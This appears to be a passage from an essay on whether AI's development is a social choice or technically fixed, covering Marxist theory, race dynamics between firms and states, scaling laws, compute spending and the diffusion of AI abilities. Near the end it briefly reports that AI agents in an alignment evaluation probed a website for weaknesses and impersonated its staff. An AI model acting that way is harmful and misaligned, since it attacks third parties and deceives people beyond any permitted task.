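The prerequisite, however, came from people who mostly wanted something else. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 431*, recalls reporting on the giant data centres that technology companies built in the early 2000s, and on software that joined the computers inside them into a single system. Machine learning did not "start to work" until 2012, when a neural network easily won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. The researchers had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Drawing a game's picture and training a neural network both involve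 doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, so for years gamers had been paying to develop the chips that AI would need. Jodi Dean's question about graphics cards points to this accident, which probably made the 2012 breakthrough happen sooner.

Drago adds three decisions that he thinks helped bring general AI decades closer. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the network design that today's language models use, instead of keeping it secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit, with donors who pledged a billion dollars and expected no return. Later it released ChatGPT, which most people in the company did not expect to succeed, and the investment boom followed. "Decades" is a guess based on experts' forecasts, which have shortened partly because the models turned out to be better than expected. A supporter of Mechanize could also say that all three decisions sped AI up, so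 they don't prove that anyone could have slowed it down. But if publishing the transformer made AI come sooner, then AI would have come later if Google had kept it secret.

In *Empire of AI* (2025), which Dean praises, the journalist Karen Hao argues that OpenAI chose to pursue AI by training ever larger models on ever more data and chips, and that other companies followed, drawing money and researchers away from different approaches. By the criterion that fits Noble's machine tools, this was a social choice only if a workable alternative lost for reasons that were not purely technical. Smaller, specialised systems were a workable alternative for many tasks, but not for building one assistant that could write code, translate and answer questions about tax. Models got better at this in a regular way as they grew, which gave OpenAI a technical reason to keep making them larger. Hao's argument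 is therefore stronger on how much the industry spent, and on what, than on whether large models would have appeared.

Evgeny Morozov's essay "The AI We Deserve" (Boston Review, 2024) goes back further, to the 1950s. Morozov argues that critics and supporters alike "reify artificial intelligence". Supporters accept the present kind of AI as the only feasible one, while its fiercest critics see it as permanently tainted by its military origins. Neither group asks what else people might have built. Morozov thinks that the early field took its idea of intelligence from the corporations and military that funded it. Its programs pursued fixed goals efficiently, like a conscientious office worker. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later said that the field would have grown much more slowly in America if its founders had needed to persuade scientists from other disciplines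 to fund it.

As an alternative, Morozov proposes computing that would help citizens explore possibilities and revise their aims. His main historical example is Project Cybersyn, an attempt by Salvador Allende's government in Chile in the early 1970s to give workers the information they needed to run nationalised industries. A coup brought down the government, so we don't know how well Cybersyn would have worked. Cybersyn was also a system for managing factories, not another way of making machines that can converse. It therefore shows that a government can want different things from computers, but not whether AI itself would have developed differently.

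Morozov's own account counts against him, because the approach that dominated for decades, in which programmers wrote explicit rules, eventually lost to neural networks. The founders' tastes therefore did not determine which approach won. Boston Review also notes that neural networks had military backers of their own, who hoped to find enemy targets in satellite pictures. But neural networks won in the 2010s because they had become better at recognising images and speech.

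Rival companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have also converged on training transformers to predict text and then rewarding them for good answers. Much of this convergence comes from borrowing rather than simultaneous invention. Ogburn noticed that societies borrow far more than they invent, because borrowing is easier. AI companies read the same papers, buy the same chips and hire one another's staff, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

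The evidence is stronger when a rival reproduces something a company has kept secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, without revealing how. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results. OpenAI had already shown that this could be done, which is a good part of what a rival needs to know. Still, the gap of only four months suggests that by 2024 this step was within easy reach of anyone with a good language model and enough chips.

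The evidence that technologies arrive in a fixed order is good for short steps and weaker for long ones. Once good language models existed, building a reasoning model took little more than skilled people and money, and several companies had both. But the first good language model came about sixty years after the first neural networks, and the route between them depended on wars, video games, and what Google's managers thought about publishing research. Given the chips and text that existed by 2015, someone would very probably have built a large language model by, say, 2040. But it could plausibly not have happened by 2022, or companies could have been spending far less than hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it by 2025.

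Barnett's own estimates give a reason to care about timing. In an earlier article, which Drago quotes, he guessed that wages had about a one-in-three chance of falling below what people need to live on within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within a century. If wages fall that far in 80 years rather than 20, two more generations will have earned their own living. Mechanize's founders reply that delay would also harm people, because full automation could bring medical cures that would greatly lengthen billions of lives. Both arguments would be pointless if nobody could affect when full automation happens.

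## Competition that pushes everyone to build

An engineer at an AI company may agree that delay would do some good but see no point in her own company slowing down, because a rival would take the lead and the technology would arrive at about the same time. Her argument, "If we don't build it, someone else will," depends only on there being a rival and on a guess about what the rival will do, not on any theory about the order of inventions.

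### Two firms and a fine

Suppose only two firms can build frontier AI. Each can race, or it can pace, slowing its work enough for safety research to keep up. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for a firm, all things considered. If both pace, each gets 8. If both race, each gets 4, since both spend more and take more risks, and neither gets ahead. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2.

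If a firm's rival paces itself, the firm gets a payoff of 8 by pacing itself and 10 by racing. If the rival races, the firm gets 2 by pacing itself and 4 by racing. Racing is better by 2 either way, so the firm doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. The rival can reason the same way, so both race and get 4 each, though each would have got 8 if both had paced themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each firm does better by breaking its promise, whether or not the other keeps its own.

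Now suppose a government fines any firm that races, and the fine costs the firm 3. A lone racer gets 7, less than the 8 it would get by pacing. If both race, each gets 1, but either could get 2 by pacing instead. Pacing is now better whatever the rival does, so both firms pace and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 2 would work, but a fine of 1 would change nothing. The government also has to catch offenders. If inspectors catch only half the racers, a fine of 3 costs 1.5 on average, and both firms go back to racing.

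### What the example leaves out

Real firms choose again with every new model. Suppose each firm paces for as long as the other does, but races permanently after the other races. A firm that races first gains 2 in that round and loses 4 in every later round. If there is always at least a one in three chance of another round, each firm does at least as well by pacing. Rivals can therefore restrain each other without a government, provided they can see what the other is doing and don't think the next model will end the contest.

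The example also leaves out catastrophes that would hurt both firms. Suppose that if either firm races, the risk of disaster lowers both firms' expected payoffs by 3, and that a second racer adds nothing to the risk. A firm should then pace if its rival does, since it gets 8 rather than 7. If its rival races, it faces the risk either way, so it should race too and get 1 rather than −1.

| What the firms do | No rule | Fine of 3 for racing | Shared harm of 3 if anyone races |
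|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 8 and 8 | 8 and 8 | 8 and 8 |
| One races, one paces | 10 and 2 | 7 and 2 | 7 and −1 |
| Both race | 4 and 4 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

When the harm is shared, a firm should pace if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pace. If the expected harm were 10 instead of 3, a probability above one in five would be enough. Fear of a common disaster therefore makes restraint easier, but two frightened firms that distrust each other can still end up racing.

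Adding firms mostly makes things worse. With ten firms, at least one is more likely to cheat, cheating is harder to detect, and a firm that slows down alone has little effect on the field's pace. No one knows the real payoffs either, so a firm that overestimates the benefit of coming first may race when slowing down would serve it better.

The numbers also cover only the firms. When bakeries compete, their customers get cheaper bread, and a pact among bakers to slow down would be a cartel, which the law usually forbids. Whether 8 and 8 is good for everyone else depends on whether a race to build frontier AI would mostly benefit them, as with bread, or endanger them, as with explosives.

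### Marx's coercive laws

In a footnote to *Capital*, Marx reports that in 1863 twenty-six firms with potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law to limit children's working hours. They deplored the trade's evils but said that no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could prevent them. A later case supports their claim. Mill owners in Blackburn agreed to shorten hours for a fixed period ending in November 1871. The richer owners used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones, who then urged their workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised them money for the campaign.

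According to Marx, competition imposes the laws of capitalist production on each capitalist as "external coercive laws", so overwork does not depend on the individual capitalist's good or ill will.

Two chapters later, Marx explains how competition spreads new techniques. Suppose manufacturers make twelve articles in a twelve-hour day and sell each for a shilling, or twelve pence. The materials account for sixpence, and an hour's labour adds the other sixpence. One manufacturer then finds a way to make twenty-four a day. Each of his articles takes only half an hour's labour, so it is worth ninepence. He sells them at tenpence, undercutting his rivals while making an extra penny on each. They have to adopt the new method or lose their customers. Once they all have, the price falls to ninepence and the extra penny disappears. Economists who reject the labour theory of value can tell almost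 the same story, replacing labour time with the innovator's lower costs.

Moishe Postone, a Marxist historian and social theorist, made this the centre of *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993). He calls it a treadmill. An hour's labour added sixpence of value before the invention and still adds sixpence after it, though the worker now makes twice as much. In a passage that Winn quotes in *The treadmill of capitalism*, Postone argues that higher productivity only sets a new norm for how long work should take, and so increases the compulsion on producers rather than relieving it. He concludes that capitalism is most basically the rule of people by structures they create, and that class rule is secondary.

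The Danish philosopher Søren Mau took the title of *Mute Compulsion* (2019) from Marx's remark that, once capitalism exists, the "mute compulsion of economic relations" is usually enough to keep workers under capitalists. Mau distinguishes this economic power, which rearranges the conditions in which people have to make a living, from violence, which acts on their bodies, and ideology, which acts on their beliefs. He writes that markets transmit commands, although economists think they transmit information. When the price is tenpence, for example, a slower manufacturer has to change his methods or close.

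If Postone and Mau are right, critics who accuse AI executives of hiding their choices overlook how competition limits those choices. An executive who sees that competition is a human arrangement still has to match her rivals' models, just as the potters had to match their rivals' hours. Replacing her would not remove this pressure, since her successor would face the same prices and investors. Her decision to race would then be no more a free choice than the slower manufacturer's decision to halve his labour time.

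### Who can leave the race

Other critics put more weight on decisions by particular people. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick argues that we should regard AI as a "capitalist instrument" that speeds up existing trends, such as the concentration of wealth. He relies on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who held that one of the most important political decisions about a technology comes very early, when people decide whether to pursue it at all.

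Winner's example was a mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California, Davis. Only well-funded growers could afford it, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, with a loss of some 32,000 jobs. A small grower in 1970 was under the kind of compulsion Marx described. But no competitor compelled the university to develop the harvester, and the university could have worked on something small farms could use.

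In Marx's own example, the manufacturer who first doubles productivity does it for the extra penny, and the law of competition then "forces" his competitors to follow. So "someone else will" is a more convincing reason from the tenth firm to enter a field than from the firm that is leading it. Google could have felt forced to match ChatGPT, but OpenAI, which released it, could hardly have felt that.

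A company can leave frontier AI, though it can't easily stay at the frontier while moving slowly. The Blackburn mill owners had one trade, and losing their customers could ruin them. But Walmart and the American railways have never trained a frontier model and still make money, and Google and Meta could live on advertising for a long time. The claim that no single firm can leave is true of capitalism as a whole, because a firm that gives up one business must find profits in another.

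Mau accepts part of this. But he criticises Postone for treating the rule of one class over another as merely an effect of the impersonal compulsion everyone is under. He argues that competition between firms and the power of owners over workers are separate sources of capital's power, and that neither reduces to the other. Employers and workers both depend on the market, but employers enter it to make a profit and workers enter it to survive. An AI executive who refuses to race may lose a fortune and a job but will probably still be rich, while a clerk whose employer buys the model has much less freedom to refuse.

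The two camps also disagree about the remedy. Postone denied that a workers' victory over owners would end capitalism, a position that the socialist group Workers' Liberty disputes. He has a point, because workers who took over just one AI company would still face the same rivals. But he leaves it unclear who else could end the compulsion. The potters sought a more modest remedy from Parliament.

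### Dafoe's selection argument

Allan Dafoe's view that competition "forces us through" the doors technology opens predates his 2025 interview and does not rely on Marx. In a 2015 article he called it "military-economic adaptationism". On this view, people adopt or refuse technologies for many reasons, but a society whose technology makes it richer or better armed tends to conquer, absorb or outlast its neighbours, and neighbours who foresee this copy its technology. G. A. Cohen's theory that societies end up with whatever develops production lacked a mechanism like natural selection, which Dafoe's account supplies.

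Dafoe thinks determinists and their opponents can both be right, largely because they look at different scales. Someone who follows one kind of machine over a few decades, as David Noble did with machine tools, will find bargaining, favouritism and accident, while someone who compares all the world's states over several centuries will find that nearly all of them ended up with guns, railways and factories.

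From the 1630s, Japan's rulers kept out most foreign trade and let gunmaking stagnate, and for two centuries no rival took advantage of this. In 1853 American warships arrived, and twenty years later Japan was conscripting a modern army. A delay of more than two hundred years would be a great success for anyone trying to slow AI, even if a determinist can say that Japan could not refuse modern weapons forever.

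Dafoe's argument is a serious challenge to Marxists, because states can be military rivals without a market. The Soviet Union had no capitalists, and it tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. If states would race to build AI under any economic system, abolishing capitalism would not remove the pressure to build it. Marxists can fairly answer that private companies and their investors are paying for most of the present race, but a socialist government with a hostile neighbour might well fund AI too.

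Selection of this kind also requires a rival who stays outside any agreement. If every state able to build frontier AI agreed to limit its pace and could check that the others complied, no rival would benefit from their restraint. And Dafoe's theory is about long periods and large groups, whereas people who say "someone else will" are usually defending one company's plans for next year. At that scale, his theory allows for plenty of choice.

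### Is "someone else will" a reification?

The sentence correctly describes a conditional necessity if the speaker keeps the condition in mind. "While nobody penalises racing, a rival will build what we don't" could be true for either firm in the two-firm example. The claim becomes a reification when the speaker drops the condition and the result looks like something AI does by itself. In the four-part test drawn from Lukács, competition is the relation between people, and every new release by a rival renews the appearance that AI advances by itself. The remaining question is whether the speaker adapts to the arrangement or tries to change it.

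By this test, the potters were not reifying competition. They said it left them no choice, but they also asked Parliament to change it. An engineer who thinks her resignation would achieve nothing, and never considers whether a law would, is a much better example of what Lukács meant by reification.

Companies that lobby against such laws fit neither description. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A firm that says it can't slow down because of its rivals, and then opposes a rule that would bind many of them too, helps to keep that competitive pressure in place.

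The best defence of opposing such a rule is that it would not bind every competitor. If the fine in the two-firm example applies to only one firm, that firm paces while its rival races, so it gets 2 and the rival gets 10. Anyone who thinks China is in the position of the unfined firm has a reason to oppose a Californian law and support an international one. In 2023, OpenAI suggested an international inspection agency for superintelligence.

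Rules that bind only one competitor don't always do it serious harm. Marx notes that Prussian factory workers in the 1850s worked at least ten hours a week longer than English ones, whose hours Parliament had limited. Yet the English cotton trade had its most prosperous year up to that time in 1860, ten years after the Factory Act of 1850. England's lead in machinery probably explains much of this. A cotton mill could also survive losing some customers, so the comparison would fail if the first company or country to reach some level of AI could shut out all the others.

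The English laws also worked only once the government paid to enforce them. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 without funding any officials, and mill owners ignored them. When inspectors arrived after 1833, owners began moving children between shifts at irregular hours to hide how long each had worked.

### Talking a race into existence

Most of the argument about rivals who would not be fined concerns China, and some critics think Americans have partly invented the race with that country. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race is a danger separate from the race itself, because it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They did not claim that the talk was baseless, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambition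 to lead.

Rhetoric can do little in the simplest version of the two-firm example, because each firm races whatever it believes about the other. It matters a great deal once racing threatens both. Suppose two governments both pace because each thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to do so. If a campaign persuades one government that the chance is only 50 per cent, that government should race. The other sees this and races too, so the distrust that the campaign created proves justified. Talk of a finish line also makes things worse, because a government that believes the first to get there will dominate for good has no reason to worry about how its rival will treat it in later rounds.

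According to Transformer's article, which draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. After Donald Trump returned to office, OpenAI sent his administration proposals for its AI plan that mentioned China more than thirty times.

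China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, by contrast, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention general AI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 goes no further on general AI than exploring paths to it. The government has also made no concerted move to pool computing power, which a state project on the American model would need.

This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project but weaker evidence against a race, because companies can race each other without their governments planning it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build general AI, and DeepSeek matched OpenAI's reasoning model within months. But the Chinese companies have far less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The leading American companies therefore had more reason to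 say "someone else will" about one another than about China.

American administrations have also used the idea of an AI race to defend opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to justify cutting off China's supply of advanced chips, which slowed Chinese development, and the Trump administration used it to justify exporting American hardware as widely as possible. This suggests that officials and companies often invoked the race to defend what they already wanted. Neither administration, though, took it as a reason to slow American development.

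There is less evidence that the rhetoric changes what the other side does. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published a plan that began by announcing a race for "global dominance in AI". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. One remark can't show how much difference the plan made, but it is what we would expect from the example with a shared danger.

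People can also accept that the race is real without wanting to speed it up. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) takes competition between the United States and China seriously, and some contributors see the race itself as the greatest risk. It argues that traditional arms control suits general AI badly and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Governments can also revise their expectations of each other. In 2026 conservatives attacked Bernie Sanders for calling for international cooperation on AI at a panel with two Chinese scientists. A week later, according to Transformer, The Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks about AI.

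## What is technically fixed in AI

Governments can change how competition affects AI companies, as Parliament did for the potters when it limited everyone's hours, but no law can change how much a model improves when its developers use more chips. Marx distinguished rent from fertility by asking what would remain if the landlords disappeared. If the AI companies and their investors disappeared, a good deal would remain, including the effect of more chips on a model. A critic who treats the whole course of AI as a social arrangement will miss this.

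### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and developers measure its error by how little probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A scaling law is an empirical regularity that predicts how this error falls as compute, data and model size grow. In its simplest form it is

L = aC^(-b)

where L is the error, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants. Researchers estimate the constants by training a series of models of increasing size and plotting error against compute. On logarithmic axes the points fall close to a straight line, and b is the steepness of its descent.

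If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(-0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by about 11 per cent again. A model with an error of 2.0 would get to 1.78 with ten times the compute and to 1.59 with a hundred times. On the usual measure of error, the probability the model typically gives to the right word would rise from about 14 per cent to 17 and then to 20. Halving the error would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

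No model can remove all of this error, because nobody can be sure of the next word in a novel. The removable part falls faster than the total as compute grows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates that halving it takes about 90 times the compute, which corresponds to a b of about 0.15.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known scaling laws for language models in 2020. According to *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), they found the same smooth relationship across a more than ten-million-fold range. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making models larger without giving them enough text to learn from. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion adjustable numbers and learned from 1.4 trillion words and word fragments, outperformed Gopher, a model four times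 its size.

The laws leave some room for commercial choices. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) mentions later research which found that a company expecting heavy use may do better to train a smaller model for longer, since it costs less to run.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, up to today's frontier models. But they call these laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", which may fail at levels of compute that nobody has tried. Lower error doesn't guarantee a more useful product either. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the laws. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that developers now get much of their progress from later stages of training,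 such as rewarding good answers, for which companies have published few scaling laws.

None of this depends on who owns the chips, so a ministry in a socialist country that trained the same models on the same text would find the same line. OpenAI's leaders could fairly have pointed to that line when they wrote in 2023 of "the technological path we are on".

### The curve and the budget

The formula has no variable for dates or money. It predicts how well a model would do with a thousand times today's compute, but not whether anyone will build that model, just as a table of boiling points can't be used to predict whether anyone will boil gold. Compute, the C in the formula, increases because people pay for it.

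Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023.

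The largest training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only by taking a rising share of it. Once that share stops rising, chip production would have to speed up to sustain their growth. Epoch AI thinks this would require dramatic economic changes, since capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Fivefold growth therefore can't continue forever, but the scaling law could still hold even if everyone stopped paying for larger runs.

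Each step of the growth also requires a contract, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one case in detail. In November 2025 Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was under $9 billion, announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Investors led by Apollo, an asset manager, later committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips. A company that exists only for this purpose leases the chips to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips and profits from each sale, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the lenders with that protection, who are also repaid first, get 5.75 per cent interest, while the lenders without it get 8.5 per cent.

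Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, and on this evidence that seems right. But lenders charging 8.5 per cent are accounting for the risk that payments will stop, and Broadcom's promise would be unnecessary if payment were certain. Bengio and colleagues expect that companies may cut these investments sharply if they fail to produce revenue, and that progress would then depend much more on better algorithms.

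### Moore's law as a target

People who treat a growth trend as a fact of nature usually have Moore's law in mind. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a five-point graph and predicted that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he revised the prediction to a doubling every two years.

Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's law looked accurate for so long because its meaning kept changing. Moore had expected growth in chip density to slow by about 1980, after a new type of memory chip had come into use. That chip failed, and the slowdown came almost at once. Memory chips then doubled in density about every 26 months, and people called that Moore's law too. A graph that Moore's partner Robert Noyce made famous in 1977 had no points between 1965 and 1968 because Moore had left out chips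 that fell short of what manufacturers could have made.

After that, the law became a target. Moore had by then co-founded Intel, which depended on other companies for its materials and equipment. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), he and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the national, and later international, roadmaps that fixed the pace of work. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains that the industry needed such a target because making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and each supplier has to start work long before the chip exists, without knowing exactly what the others are doing. Mollick thinks competition from foreign chip makers also did much to keep up the pace.

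Mody adds that even chief executives were largely locked in, because they believed that their collaborators and competitors were. They all did what kept Moore's law going, "yet everyone’s experience is that they are subject to it". This is very close to what Lukács meant by reification, because a relation between firms looked like a property of silicon, and the firms' daily planning maintained that appearance. The people who wrote the roadmaps were presumably less misled than their customers, since they knew they were choosing a target.

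Moore's law would have been useless as a target if physics had not allowed it. The American engineer Carver Mead gave the law credibility by showing that transistors worked better as they shrank, when most people assumed the opposite, according to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues note that passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because of practical limits. Coordination among airlines could not have removed those limits.

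AI has regularities of both kinds, and they are easy to confuse. The scaling law relates a model's error to its training compute, and would hold however fast compute grew. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute is more like Moore's law, since companies, lenders and chip makers sustain it by planning around it. When someone says that scaling laws will give us far more capable AI by 2030, the laws support the predicted gain in capability, but the date depends on spending plans.

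### Why abilities spread

If a public authority took over every leading AI company, it could cut their spending but would still find AI hard to contain, for reasons that have little to do with ownership.

One technical fact is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training a program to label pictures with 93 per cent accuracy, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips became cheaper for the same work and researchers found methods that needed less computation. For language models, Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that better methods alone cut the necessary compute by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that costs $500 million to train today, about the price of a frontier run, would cost about $19 million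 in three years and $2 million in five.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which more developers can reach a given ability, from a performance effect, in which every developer can go further with the same money. A leader can therefore stay ahead while everything it achieved three years ago becomes commonplace. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that cheaper computing hasn't lowered total spending, because use has grown faster than costs have fallen.

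The speed of this fall is partly social, because researchers have to look for the savings. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. If companies cut their experiments, they would find savings more slowly. Costs can stop falling, but they are unlikely to rise much again, because people don't forget cheaper methods once they know them.

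Knowledge is also easy to publish and impossible to recall. The main lesson of Chinchilla, that developers should increase a model's data along with its size, fits in a sentence, and any developer who read it could use it. A trained model is nearly as portable. If each of Chinchilla's 70 billion numbers, called weights, takes two bytes, the model takes 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory card. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) group data, algorithms and trained models together as things that people can share without losing them, which makes them inherently difficult to control. A company chooses whether to release its model's weights, but Pilz and colleagues stress that it can't undo a release. A public owner couldn't either, and would face the same risk of theft.

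A model's abilities can spread even if its weights stay secret. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This takes only the access that any customer has. The stronger model's owner can forbid distillation in its terms of service and block customers who ask suspiciously many questions, but anyone who can read the answers can still train a model on them. Giving fewer people access would work better, but a company would lose revenue and a ministry would provide less public benefit.

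### How far behind the followers are

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best at hacking tasks among models whose weights anyone can download. It scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. Fogelson and colleagues say that cheaper open models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year.

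Chips alone would suggest a longer delay. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, that fourteenfold difference amounts to more than a year and a half of growth. The comparison is rough, since a data centre's capacity is not the compute used in a training run, and Z.ai may well train its models elsewhere. Still, it suggests that followers close much of the gap with published methods, open models and distillation, which cost less than making the discoveries first. This also makes them dependent on the leaders. If the leaders slowed down, the followers would catch up and then have to pay for discoveries themselves.

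The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Suppose the leader's model gets 99.9 per cent of steps right and the follower's gets 99 per cent. An engineer who checks every step will hardly notice the difference. If she lets the models do a hundred-step job unchecked, the leader's will finish without a mistake about 90 per cent of the time and the follower's about 37 per cent.

Fogelson and colleagues generalise this. If a score has a ceiling, such as the share of correct answers, developers on a fixed budget eventually catch up with those who spend ever more, because both end up close to the ceiling. If a score has no ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete, the bigger spenders can stay ahead forever unless the score rises extremely slowly with compute. A company is therefore unlikely to keep a particular ability to itself for long, but the richest companies may well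 keep the most advanced abilities at any given time.

### Chips are easier to control

Chips are much easier to control than ideas. Outsiders can find the data centres that house them. Epoch AI, which has no inspection powers, has mapped 86 sites that it estimates hold 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Nobody could map the copies of a file this way. Sastry and colleagues add that suppliers can deny chips to particular buyers, that computing power is easy to measure, and that a few companies dominate the design of AI chips, their manufacture, and the production of the machines that print the finest circuits.

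Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the global total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Marx expected large capitals to absorb small ones, and his followers have good reasons to object when this happens. But the same concentration makes frontier AI easier to regulate. Fewer than a hundred sites hold nearly half of all AI compute, whereas the British factory inspectors of the 1830s had thousands of mills to visit.

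This advantage gradually shrinks as the compute needed for a given ability falls. Suppose a law covers every training run above 10^26 operations. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds a year, after three years a developer could reach the same ability with less than 4 × 10^24 operations, far below the limit. The law would still cover developers at the frontier but miss those who reached the same ability later. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They add that some dangerous models may need little compute, that companies will try to evade controls, and that whoever controls the chips may gain too much power and learn other people's secrets. So control over chips works best on the newest abilities, for a few years at a time, and only while governments can still restrain AI.

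### Machines that act

Marx's theory of fetishism explains why things seem to act by themselves when people are really the ones acting. In *Capital*, he joked that a table, once it becomes a commodity, stands on its head and evolves "grotesque ideas" out of "its wooden brain". AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, don't fit the theory well because, unlike tables or prices, they do act. In October 2026, during an outside company's alignment evaluation, agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. They got no private data.

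Agents now also do part of the work of improving AI. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which a model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models. If AI improves AI, the technology starts to look as if it develops by its own logic, as technological determinists say.

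Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop would speed itself up even if companies added no more staff or chips. If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of more than 1 per cent, progress accelerates by itself. If it leads to less, each round adds less than the one before, and the effect dies away.

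They measure capability in points on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. Using rough estimates for the other quantities, they calculate that the loop sustains itself if one more point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, a 1 per cent improvement leads to another of a little under 0.6 per cent, then about 0.3 per cent, and so on, for about 2.3 per cent in total.

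Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A shortage of chips for experiments could slow such an acceleration, as could work that agents still do badly. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met its standard for an employee.

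AI agents get their skill from people, because they learned from text that millions of people wrote and from examples that badly paid workers labelled. A Marxist could therefore reply that the agents' activity is still an appearance, and that what looks like the machine's ability is human labour in another form. The source of the skill matters for the question of whom the companies should pay, but the agents are still the ones acting, just as a surgeon who learned from her teachers is still the one who operates. The check on rent and fertility clearly supports this. If people stopped buying and selling, linen would have no price, but an agent with electricity and an internet connection could still probe a website.

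The ability of agents to act is therefore a technical fact, but people give them their tasks and resources. Somebody gave the agents in October a goal and an internet connection. The share of research compute used by OpenAI's coding agents grew a hundredfold because people at OpenAI decided to use them more. Cunningham and colleagues similarly write that "automatability does not imply automation", since companies may keep employing researchers whom AI could replace.

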